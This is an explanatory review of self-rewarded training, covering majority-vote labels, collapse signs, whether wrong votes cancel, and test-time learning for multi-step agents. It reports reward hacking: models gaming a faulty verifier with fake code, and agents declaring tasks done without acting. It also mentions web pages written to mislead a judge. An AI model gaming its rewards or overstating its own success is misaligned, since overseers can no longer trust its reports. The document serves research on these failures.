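A program can track entropy, response length, agreement and repetition without knowing any correct answers. Any of these measures can help detect collapse, but none is fully reliable.

Entropy usually falls. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, one measure of it dropped from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, compared with 0.92 in the run with real test cases. But the collapsed model that answered 1 to everything had very high entropy, because it wrote almost random text around that answer. Entropy also rose erratically when Wu and colleagues ran TTRL. An alarm set only for low entropy would not have gone off in either case.

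Shorter responses can be an improvement, as they were when TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest MATH-500 problems. Agreement on each question rises in both successful and failed runs. Repetition is a more specific sign of collapse because it has little to do with solving a problem. In the code experiments, repetition rose at least 17-fold with confidence rewards but only doubled with real test cases. However, a model can collapse without repeating itself.

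A sudden change in the vote reward or in the KL divergence from the original model may be more informative than any particular level of either. Shafayat and colleagues saw both jump just as accuracy began to collapse. Computing the divergence requires only a copy of the original weights.

Another useful check is whether unrelated questions receive the same final answer. This would have caught the models that answered 0 or 1 to everything, but it does not catch every collapse. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. In the simulations, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the small transformer, the answers stayed balanced and confident, but accuracy fell to chance because the answers followed a different shared pattern unrelated to the task.

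None of these measurements shows whether the pseudo-labels are correct, whether confidence still tracks correctness, or whether accuracy has passed its peak. In a deployed agent, length and entropy also change when users bring different tasks. Running every version of the model on the same prompts removes this effect, but detecting a loss of accuracy still requires knowing the correct answers to those prompts.

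## The objection that wrong votes cancel out

A model that trains repeatedly on one question usually locks in the answer it started with. In ordinary training, though, each weight update combines the votes on dozens or hundreds of questions. If the mistakes on those questions are unrelated, they may largely cancel, while whatever the correct votes have in common adds up. Wilson and colleagues make this argument with measurements from five models, and it is probably the best reason to think that updates without a gate usually do little harm. A different reason comes from He and colleagues, who found that training on a small set of questions did not cause collapse, even when nearly all of the majority answers were wrong.

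### One update adds up many questions

A batch is the set of questions that contribute to one update. Each question $i$ adds a push on the weights, its gradient $g_i$, and the update $G$ is the sum of these pushes. If the majority answer is correct, voting and an answer key produce the same rewards and therefore the same push. The error in the whole update comes only from the questions with wrong majorities:

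$$E = G_{\text{vote}} - G_{\text{true}} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{majority wrong}} \left(g_i^{\text{vote}} - g_i^{\text{true}}\right)$$

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, the share was at most 0.38% for two Qwen3 models. It was 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in batches of 64.

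These figures understate the share, because the measure grows with the square of the change. A step ten times as long raised it about a hundredfold. The square roots of the figures are about 6% and 9%, so the rest of the batch still clearly has more influence on a question than its own votes do.

The rest of the batch can therefore outweigh the effect of a wrong label. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and on 82% of these the update from the whole batch still made correct rollouts more likely. The other questions helped almost exactly as much when their labels came from votes as when the labels were true.

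The questions probably have their answer format in common, among other things. In the run with true labels, the share of responses with no readable final answer fell from a third at the first step to 16% by the eighth. A response without a readable answer gets no reward under either kind of label, so the model learns to finish with a boxed answer even when the label is wrong.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

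An update based on votes can be too short, or it can point in the wrong direction. Wilson and colleagues separate the two:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\gamma)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\gamma$ is the part of the true-label update that the votes fail to deliver, and its effect is much like that of a smaller step size. $E_\perp$ is at right angles to the true-label update, so it moves the model somewhere that the true labels would not. The misdirection $R$ is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{true}}$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels, then

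$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

$s_e$ is the typical length of one question's error, and $s_g$ is the typical length of one question's true-label gradient. The coherence $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors on two different questions, and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between their true-label gradients. Coherence is 0 when the directions are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

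Unrelated pushes add up like the steps of a random walk, so 100 of them move the weights only about ten times as far as one, whereas 100 identical pushes move them 100 times as far. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors are unrelated, misdirection is 51% in batches of eight, 22% in batches of 256 and 12% in batches of 1,024. If the errors are as coherent as the true gradients, misdirection is 52%, 35% and 32% at the same batch sizes, and no batch size brings it below 30%. The error rate affects the size of the misdirection, but the coherence of the errors determines whether it vanishes in large batches.

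### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues sampled rollouts from each model and scored them twice, once with votes and once with true labels, to compare the resulting updates. They measured agreement by the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Two true-label updates from different questions agree only partly, so their agreement, shown in the first column of figures, is the best one could reasonably expect from votes. The last column gives the estimated cosine for an unlimited number of questions, with a 95% confidence interval. Sampling error can push this estimate above 1.

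| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

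On average, votes pushed all five models in nearly the same direction as true labels, although the intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to allow an angle of about 20 degrees between the two directions. The difference in coherence between the true-label gradients and the vote errors explains this result. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on the others. The vote errors had a coherence of 0.0004 or less, about the same as a random reward would produce.

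The comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 rollouts were correct or all were wrong, because true labels contribute nothing to the update there. This exclusion favours voting, because votes can still reward a popular wrong answer when every rollout is wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it removed 92 of 256 questions. Including them raised misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75, but it also made the update longer, so the angle to the true-label update widened only from about 22 to 28 degrees. Questions with no correct rollout do add error, but they did not reverse the update's direction in this batch.

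### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues tested the importance of coherence by corrupting the true labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they reversed rewards at random, the estimated cosine between the resulting update and the true one stayed at about 1, whether they reversed 20% or about 30% of them. When they instead rewarded the shortest wrong rollouts and penalised the longest correct ones, the cosine fell to 0.29 at 20% and to −0.13 at about 30%, where the update pointed slightly away from the true one. They also prove that reversing each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the model should still learn in the right direction, but at 40% of the normal speed.

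Rewards based on confidence do worse than votes because they favour confident answers on every question, and this shared preference doesn't cancel out. With response length held constant, the estimated cosine for the self-certainty reward was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but only 0.79 and 0.76 on the two Llama models. The cancellation argument therefore supports majority voting, but not every reward that a model can compute for itself.

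These are measurements of single updates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) did full training runs with a faulty verifier on decimal addition problems. With a correct verifier, two models improved from about 20% accuracy to 90%. Moderate random errors in the verifier slowed the improvement but hardly affected the final score. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to include it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code with an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

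The initial error rate did not predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. These errors came from a verifier, not votes. Wrong votes on varied competition problems probably behave more like the random errors, but wrong votes should behave more like the accepted word if one cause produces the same mistake on many tasks.

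Random errors can also be harmful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy verifiers, describes runs in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning in that case. Training can therefore be unstable even when the updates point in the right direction on average.

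### What twenty steps of training repaired

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true labels, using the same 256 questions at each step, and tested it on MATH-500, which has almost no overlap with the training set. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. After 20 steps with votes, it was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Drawing fresh samples from an unchanged model would flip about 7%. Only three of the other 68 majorities went from right to wrong.

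The training used no votes on these problems, so the repairs must have come through the shared weights. This is good evidence that training with votes can do more than entrench existing answers. It is less clear how much the votes contributed, because Qwen models also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge.

Training on true labels still produced a better model than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points, about nine-tenths of the 26.2-point gain from true labels. But votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to only 77.2%, about a quarter of the gain from true labels, which raised it to 84.5%. Cancellation is supposed to let training correct false majorities, but most of them stayed false. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in a shorter, noisier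 comparison, so the cause is probably not a lack of averaging within each batch.

Errors may also build up across steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true-label updates. The sum of the errors grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594, compared with about 0.540 if the sign of each error were chosen at random. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.005$).

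An alignment of 0.03 matters little over nine steps, but in sums of this kind the shared part overtakes the random part after about 33 terms (1/0.03), and many test-time runs last for hundreds of steps. If both alignments stayed constant, the accumulated error would remain small relative to the true-label signal, but the ratio between them would stop shrinking. The alignments may also change during a run. In the run with votes, the gap between the vote reward and real accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points, and entropy rose sharply after step 15. Both runs ended at step 26, long before the step where other researchers have seen collapse under comparable settings.

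### Training on a few dozen questions

The small-data experiments ran for longer. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random sets of 32 to 16,384 competition problems, using 600 updates of 32 problems each for every set. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training remained stable with 32 and 128 problems. With 512 or more, the vote reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Across three random seeds, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

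They also trained the model on the 40 problems of an AMC test, which all fitted in a single batch. Accuracy and the vote reward rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. This is the most reassuring of the experiments for someone with a fixed list of problems to solve, because it matches how TTRL is normally used.

He and colleagues then tried to make training on a small set of problems fail. They sampled 64 answers to each of the roughly 17,000 problems in their collection and chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and held more than 40% of the votes. During training, which used eight votes per problem, the most common answer was correct on one or two of the 32 problems at a few early steps. After 100 steps it was correct on none, and agreement continued to rise. Yet the model did not collapse, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and the AMC problems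 improved.

The experiment shows that wrong votes need not damage a model's general ability, but the model still gave wrong answers to the 32 questions that supplied those votes. Before training, a second attempt at one of these questions had some chance of giving a different and perhaps correct answer. Afterwards, the model repeated the wrong one with more confidence. A developer who looked only at the two tests would miss this and call the training a success.

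### Two explanations side by side

He et al. suggest that a small set causes local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. This explanation leads to different predictions from cancellation.

| | Cancellation | Local overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Wilson and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| Why wrong votes do little harm | Unrelated errors cancel in a large batch | A few problems barely change the policy elsewhere |
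| Effect of adding varied questions | Less misdirection | More risk of collapse |
| A question with a wrong majority | Other questions may correct it | It stays wrong |
| Length of the runs | 26 steps | 600 steps |

The evidence for local overfitting is fairly weak. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference is weak grounds for calling one change harmless and the other harmful. He and colleagues also measured the divergence only on the training problems, so it is unknown how far the policy had moved on others.

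A purely local change also cannot explain why accuracy improved on other tests. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident rollout was mostly wrong. Each time, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two whose answers had changed this way when the model trained on them directly. The model therefore already leaned towards the correct answers, but training on one problem still affected others.

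Cancellation allows for such effects but does not explain why using more questions leads to collapse. Ding's theory of a shared shift explains this better, because a larger set of questions gives the shift more time to grow before the questions settle. Larger batches help only a little. In the simulations, a batch 16 times larger raised the number of questions needed for collapse from 355 to 765.

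In Ding's theory, the questions' pushes towards a common answer cancel at first, much as the vote errors did in Wilson and colleagues' data, and a net push builds up only later. If the theory is right, the policy could still collapse after several hundred steps even when errors look unrelated after 20. This might reconcile the results, but it isn't established, because Ding tested the theory only in simulations and a small transformer.

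Ding also describes how training on one question can counteract collapse by making a model more confident in the different answers it already prefers on other questions. If this effect is strong enough, the theory predicts no collapse for a set of any size. In some of the small networks, however, training soon weakened the effect.

### From training runs to a deployed agent

None of these studies trained an agent on one person's stream of requests. The conditions under which errors did or did not cancel suggest that, for such an agent, cancellation should be weakest when batches are small, when the same requests recur, and when one misconception affects many tasks.

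A personal agent may have only a handful of tasks before each update. Wilson and colleagues found that with a single question, the cosine between the vote update and the true-label update averaged only 0.5 to 0.6. The two updates are identical whenever the majority is right, so the entire shortfall from 1 comes from questions with wrong majorities. Depending on the model, it took about 37 to 66 questions for the shared part of the true-label gradients to outweigh the part specific to each question. In batches of eight, a question's own gradient accounted for 3% to 30% of the change in its output on their squared measure, or roughly 18% to 55% of the size of the change.

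In experiments by He and colleagues, training with the smallest updates collapsed within 20 steps. This is only weak evidence about small batches, because those updates also relied on outdated rollouts. A provider could form larger batches by combining tasks from many users, but the agent would then no longer have separate weights for each user.

Repeated requests weaken cancellation in another way. An agent that prepares the same accounts every month, and misreads the same column each time, casts nearly the same wrong vote at every update. Studies of noisy rewards offer little evidence about this case. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for example, draws errors afresh each time a coding task recurs in its controlled experiments, and states that this does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. The 32 problems with false majorities are a closer match, and their wrong answers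 became permanent.

A shared misconception can cause related errors across different tasks, much as if the agent were repeating one task. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a company's financial year starts in January will make related mistakes in its forecasts, budgets and tax summaries. Varied competition problems contain few errors of this kind, so they are a favourable test of the claim that wrong votes cancel out. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions and on prompts that recur often enough for their errors to accumulate.

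Hwang and colleagues came closest to testing small groups directly, by training a model on sets of 2 to 64 multiple-choice questions. In sets of 64, sharing the weights across questions changed how often the model settled on each answer letter, and these changes correlated at 0.97 with predictions made before training. The influence of the other questions was therefore largely systematic and did not average out. But a preference for one letter can affect every multiple-choice question at once, and free-form answers offer fewer such shortcuts.

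More variety would not make a long stream safe either. The largest set used by He and colleagues resembles a stream of new tasks, since the model saw most problems only once, yet training on it still ended in reward hacking. With batches of 64, the same model had completed a full pass over the collection without collapsing, but that took only about 270 updates instead of 600. The number of updates may therefore matter as much as the number of tasks.

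On this evidence, ungated updates do little harm to a model's general ability when the model trains on a small, fixed set of problems and the developer restores the original weights afterwards. They also seem fairly safe in a short run with large, varied batches, if most majority answers are correct and the wrong ones have unrelated causes. In both cases, users can still be harmed if the majority answer to their own question was wrong. An agent that keeps its updates and works on a narrow range of tasks for months meets few of these conditions.

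A developer could test this before any updates by collecting a few hundred of one user's past tasks with known answers and measuring the coherence of the vote errors. High coherence would be a clear warning against updating. Low coherence would support a short training run with large batches, but the developer would have to repeat the measurement during training, because errors that are unrelated at first can align later.

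## Agents that act over many steps

Most of the experiments described so far end in a short answer that a program can compare with other answers. An agent's rollout, which researchers usually call an episode, may run to dozens of steps and often produces no such answer to vote on. Two episodes that book the same flight can contain different clicks in a different order, and the outcome is a change in an airline's database. A program can still count votes on a single step if the possible actions are labels, such as the numbers of the buttons on a page, but the winner is only the action the model chooses most often at that step.

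Each action also changes what the agent observes next. Once the agent takes different actions in two rollouts, it sees different pages or files in each, so the later steps are no longer attempts at the same problem. A reward given only at the end applies to every step, including the poor steps of a successful episode and the good steps of a failed one.

The policy also has much more influence on its own training data. A mathematics question stays the same however the model answers it, but an agent that keeps opening the wrong menu keeps seeing that menu, so its next update uses even more text about it.

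Some actions are irreversible. TTRL uses only computation when it samples 64 answers to a question, but an agent that tried a purchase 64 times to find the majority choice would place 64 real orders. In a live account, the agent usually gets one rollout per task, so GRPO has no group to average over.

### A failing action that earns a reward

*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that has to put two bars of soap in a bin. It picks up one bar, finds that it can't take the second as well, puts the first one down and picks up the other. It then keeps picking up and putting down soap until it runs out of steps, without ever going to the bin. The weights did not change during this episode, so the loop came from the model as it was and the text building up in its context.

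Suppose that whenever the agent stands at the counter holding one bar, it swaps bars with probability 0.7 and carries the bar to the bin with probability 0.3. After each choice, the model scores its own action, and REINFORCE updates the weights. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of GRPO, and its basic form multiplies each update by the reward itself instead of an advantage. If the two choices have separate logits and the step size is 0.5, a swap with reward $r$ widens the gap between the logits by $r(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of swapping.

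After a swap, the environment reports that the agent has picked up the second bar. The task requires that bar, so a model that judges one step at a time may well count the swap as progress and give it a reward of 1. The table shows the probability of swapping again after each failure under that reward and two others.

| Swaps so far | Model's own reward, +1 | Task score, 0 | Correct judgment, −1 |
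|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

When the model generates its own reward, each time it makes the mistake it becomes more likely to repeat it. A score of zero has no effect. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a text adventure game, where an agent keeps entering GO WEST although there is no exit that way. The game awards no points for the move, and one update from such a weak signal does not correct the policy.

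If the probabilities stayed fixed, the agent would almost certainly leave the loop, since the chance of 20 swaps in a row is about 1 in 1,250. With the self-assigned reward, the chance is about 1 in 11. After 20 straight swaps, the probability of swapping is 0.95, and the next episode starts with that probability unless someone resets the weights.

A group of rollouts might not help. Suppose six of eight copies of the agent swap and earn 1, while two walk towards the bin and earn 0 because they haven't put anything in it yet. GRPO gives each swap an advantage of +0.58 and each correct step −1.73. If all eight swap, every advantage is zero and the loop continues.

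### Training on the text of the episode

Wang and colleagues address such loops with agentic test-time training (aTTT), which uses no reward or reinforcement learning. Every five steps, aTTT trains a small LoRA adapter by next-token prediction on the agent's latest message, the environment's latest reply or a short summary of the episode so far. This makes the chosen text more probable. The adapter stays in place until the episode ends and is then reset.

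The feedback loop also occurs in agents that act over many steps. A stuck agent writes nearly the same message each time, and training on next-token prediction makes that message more probable, whether or not the action in it worked. Wang and colleagues measured how much each training text overlapped with earlier ones. The overlap rose early in failed episodes and stayed high, while agents in successful episodes kept producing new text. Repetition is therefore a useful warning sign, though it may be as much a result of being stuck as a cause.

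aTTT therefore gives less weight to tokens in repeated phrases. If a three-token sequence has already appeared $f$ times in earlier training texts, its tokens get a weight of $1/(1+f)$, with a minimum of 0.05. A phrase counts fully the first time, half the second time and a third the third time. A new object name in the middle of a familiar sentence still counts fully, because no earlier three-token sequence contains it.

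The main test was ALFWorld, a set of 140 text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the three models.

| Model and training text | Frozen | Unfiltered updates | aTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, own messages | 50.7 | 53.1 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, environment replies | 50.7 | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, summaries | 50.7 | 52.1 | 54.3 |
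| Gemma-3-12B, own messages | 22.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, environment replies | 22.4 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, summaries | 22.4 | 25.5 | 26.7 |

Unfiltered updates did less damage than might be expected from the argument about loops. The worst result was 0.7 points below the frozen model, which is within the margin of error. But the adapter lasted only one episode, and the episodes with the most repetition would probably have failed anyway. In failed episodes, the KL divergence from the original model rose above 2.0 with unfiltered updates and stayed below 0.5 with aTTT. An agent that kept its adapter would start the next task with that drift.

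Skipping repetitive updates gave larger gains than skipping the same number at random, so the filter does more than reduce the amount of training. Training after every step instead of every fifth step removed nearly all of the benefit, leaving success at 51.0%.

On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where an agent fixes reported bugs in real software projects, aTTT raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 35.6% to 38.4% and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 57.8% to 62.7%. This experiment compared aTTT only with frozen weights, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Wang and colleagues think that aTTT mainly helps a model keep using abilities it already has over a long episode. The filter detects repetition, so it doesn't reduce the weight of a new mistake the first time the agent makes it.

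### Learning from a single attempt

Resetting the adapter after each episode limits the harm, but it also discards whatever the agent has learned. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *One Rollout Is All You Get*, keep the adapter across a long series of tasks for agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. They allow the agent one attempt per task, with no retries, practice runs or correct answers. Their method, SOLO, works as follows:

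1. The agent attempts the task, and a separate language model judges from the screenshots and actions whether it succeeded.
2. If the judgment is success, the episode goes into a window that holds the four most recent training examples.
3. If the judgment is failure, another model call looks for a smaller task that the opening steps did complete, such as finding the right product page. A further call checks this against the next screenshot. If it agrees, those steps enter the window under the smaller task's description.
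4. Each new example triggers one small update on the whole window, provided that the window contains at least one judged success.

In step 3, SOLO rejects any opening in which more than 30% of the actions repeat the previous one, because training on it would teach the agent to keep repeating itself.

SOLO updates the model by self-distillation, training it towards its own predictions, rather than by reinforcement learning. At each token, it takes the model's four most probable choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the targets are about 0.63, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05. The update shifts probability from less likely tokens to these four and keeps them in the same order. It does not penalise any action, even in a failed episode.

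SOLO raised success rates by three to six points for two agents on three benchmarks, in each of which the agents went through a series of tasks three times. With Qwen3-VL-8B, success rose from 20.1% to 24.9% on WebArena, which uses websites modelled on real ones, and from 14.8% to 20.9% on VisualWebArena, a version that relies more on images. Two methods that kept written memories without changing the weights stayed within about two points of the frozen agent on these two benchmarks. On phone tasks, one of these methods did about as well as SOLO with one of the two agents.

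The judge was often wrong. Only 51% of the episodes it accepted on VisualWebArena were real successes, and 66% of those it accepted on WebArena. A stronger judge raised these figures to 59% and 76%, but the agent's success rate was about two points lower on both benchmarks. When the agent's own model filled all the judging roles, only 35% of the accepted VisualWebArena episodes were real successes, but the agent still beat the frozen one by 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that even a false success can contain useful behaviour. Some of the gain may also have little to do with correctness, as when random rewards improved Qwen models in mathematics.

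They also tried the simplest alternative, minimising the agent's entropy after every episode without a judge. On VisualWebArena the agent collapsed. The frozen agent completed 61 of 411 tasks on average, while the three runs with entropy minimisation completed 23, 34 and 36. By the third round, 76 to 117 of the 137 episodes ended at the first step because the agent answered or declared the task finished without doing anything. On WebArena, success stayed at about the frozen agent's level. This experiment changed both the loss and the choice of episodes, so it does not show which part of SOLO prevented the collapse.

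Wang and colleagues report several risks with their method. One of the agents took two to three more steps per episode after training, which may be early drift, and nobody has tested longer deployments. When they trained on the agent's exact actions instead of its top four choices, about three quarters of WebArena episodes ran to the step limit by the third round. Web pages written to mislead the judge could also influence the weights, which the next section discusses. Setting the adapter to zero restores the original agent exactly, but it is hard to know when to reset without correct answers, and they did not test any rule for deciding.

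### Judging smaller pieces of a web page

SOLO uses a separate model as the judge. Judging is harder for an agent that evaluates its own actions on a crowded page, because the clutter that leads it to the wrong button also makes the mistake harder to notice. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents test-time environment decomposition (TTED), a method meant to make both choosing actions and judging them easier.

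At each step, the model names a sub-goal, such as opening the order history, and copies the relevant part of the page. It proposes an action based on this excerpt. Before acting on the site, the same model scores the sub-goal and the excerpt from 0 to 5 and the action as 0 or 1. If the scores are high enough, the model takes the action. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed limit.

These scores become rewards for reinforcement learning. The algorithm is a form of REINFORCE that compares each reward with the average over a batch of steps from many tasks, so it does not need several attempts at the same step. This makes it better suited than GRPO to a site that cannot be reset. Training also includes rejected proposals, since a good sub-goal can precede a bad action.

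The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on WebArena. "Whole page" means that the model trained without splitting up the page.

| Training | Source of the reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.1% |
| Whole page | Model's own judgment | 12.5% |
| TTRL | Majority vote on actions | 13.5% |
| Whole page | True outcome | 14.8% |
| TTED | Model's own judgment | 21.0% |

Before training, Li and colleagues compared the rewards with human judgments on 82 tasks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.68 for majority voting, 0.71 for self-judgment of the whole page and 0.85 for TTED. Majority voting improved to 0.80 when it used the shorter excerpts. But voting cannot score the sub-goals and excerpts themselves, because two good ones rarely have the same wording.

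TTED outperformed training with true outcomes, but the run with true outcomes used whole pages, so the two differed in input as well as reward. Some of TTED's gain may come from working with shorter text, and the comparison does not show that a model's own judgment is a better reward than true outcomes. Without sub-goals, TTED's success rate fell to 12.4%.

More training on whole pages did not help. As the number of practice situations rose from 800 to 3,200, success went from 12.5% to 13.5% and back to 12.5%, while TTED rose from 19.4% to 21.0%. The improved agent also did better on WorkArena, a different set of office tasks, scoring 22.7%, up from 18.2% before training. These results suggest that improving the rewards matters more than adding updates. But Li and colleagues measured agreement with people only before training, and the judgments may become less reliable as the model changes.

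### Training while the user is away

A personal agent also has to find time to train. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer-based office agent that learns at two speeds. In the faster process, a language model writes short rules when episodes fail, such as making a backup before changing a file, and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. The rules take effect at once, without changing the weights.

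The slower part is reinforcement learning, which uses GRPO to train a LoRA adapter on collected episodes. The rewards come from a process reward model, which scores the steps of an attempt as well as its result. Training runs only during the user's sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. It pauses if the user comes back.

New rules can make old training data misleading. Suppose the agent changes a file without a backup and gets a low reward. The system then adds a rule requiring backups, and the agent stops making the mistake. If the old episode stayed in the training data, the next update would penalise the model for an error the rule had already fixed. MetaClaw therefore marks each episode with the version of the rules in use at the time. Whenever the rules change, it discards every episode collected under an earlier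 version.

This keeps the rewards up to date but does not make them correct. The published algorithm excludes episodes with detected failures from the training data, but undetected failures can still enter. It deploys the new weights as soon as training ends, without the kind of test described in a later section.

Xia and colleagues tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated working days in two parts. The table gives Kimi-K2.5's results as percentages. A file task counts as complete only if its output passes every automatic check.

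| Condition | Part I, all questions | Part I, file tasks | Part II, all questions | Part II, file tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| Written rules | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| Rules and weight updates | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |

In one file task, the agent had to add a record with four fields to a log. With rules alone, it used the right date format but left out a field. After reinforcement learning, it filled in all four. This is good evidence that weight updates can make an agent follow instructions more reliably, which written notes did not do in Part I.

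The evidence is limited because Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, tested weight updates on one model and did not test those updates without the rules. In Part I, each question also came with the result of the previous one, which gave the agent outside feedback that many deployed agents lack. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly as the policy shifted towards file work.

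### Whether to change the weights at all

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most careful comparison of context and weights. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four environments (a software project, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database) in five orders. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and only attempts made before it had adapted to that task counted towards its score. They tested 14 ways of adapting and a frozen agent without memory.

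| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Frozen, no memory | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 37.0% |
| Best use of context | 49.4% |
| Best use of context, with GRPO | 51.6% |

The best way to use the context was to keep records of the agent's successful attempts in the prompt until the space ran out. This gained about 21 points, compared with 8 for GRPO. Combining it with GRPO added another 2.2 points, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. However, GRPO raised the mean with all four ways of managing the context.

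GRPO may have helped mainly by restoring checks that the agent had started to skip. With past attempts in its prompt, the agent looked up less information, which saved time, but it also submitted more database answers without running a query first. In one example, it had to divide a $119 electricity bill among four people. With past records alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each of three roommates and stopped. With GRPO's updates as well, it calculated the correct share of $29.75 and looked up its requests before finishing.

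Weight updates could also hurt performance, even with real feedback. Self-distillation, which here trained the model to match the predictions it made after seeing the outcome or a successful attempt, lowered the mean to 27.1%. On the app tasks, success fell from 57.7% to 44.8%. All these results depended on graders and on a fresh copy of the environment for every attempt, so they provide little evidence about an agent that has to judge its own work in a live account.

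The EvoTest study favours frozen weights more strongly, but its main comparison is uneven because the frozen and trained agents used different language models. In EvoTest, an agent plays the same text adventure several times, and after each game a second model rewrites the agent's prompt, memory and settings. Averaged over six games, this method earned 47% to 50% of the available points, while GRPO, with the game score as its reward, earned 30%. When He and colleagues used Qwen3-32B throughout on three of the games, EvoTest averaged 35% and GRPO 31%, and GRPO did better on one game. The difference in speed is clearer. A weight update took 5 to 10 minutes on four high-end processors, while rewriting the agent's instructions took 20 to 30 seconds.

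Applying the same kind of update to every query is also a poor policy. In *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026), always training on the supplied text raised scores on questions about a passage by 43 points but lowered mathematics scores by 37. Lu and Kankanhalli trained a model to decide for each query whether to train and which method to use. They used single queries, chosen mostly because training could help with them.

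The best update method also depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning was best at replacing outdated facts, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. Rewards are also noisy when a deployed agent scores its own work.

These results support the earlier conclusion that memory suits most of the facts an agent needs in a job, but memory is not always enough. SOLO did better than two memory methods on websites. When Wang and colleagues put aTTT's summaries into the prompt instead of the weights, the success rate on the household tasks was 49.3%, slightly below the frozen agent's.

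Weight updates are easier to justify for habits that notes fail to change, such as checking work before submitting it, completing every part of a file or getting out of a loop. A misleading reward can damage these same habits, as the soap example shows. Before letting an agent keep such updates, a developer needs some way to tell whether the agent now finishes more tasks or only rates its own steps higher.

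## Safety behaviour and hostile inputs

The weights that let a model do mathematics or operate a browser also determine whether it refuses a harmful request, so an update meant to improve task scores can change refusals. When the reward comes from a vote among the model's answers, a refusal counts as one more possible answer and is rewarded only if it is the most common.

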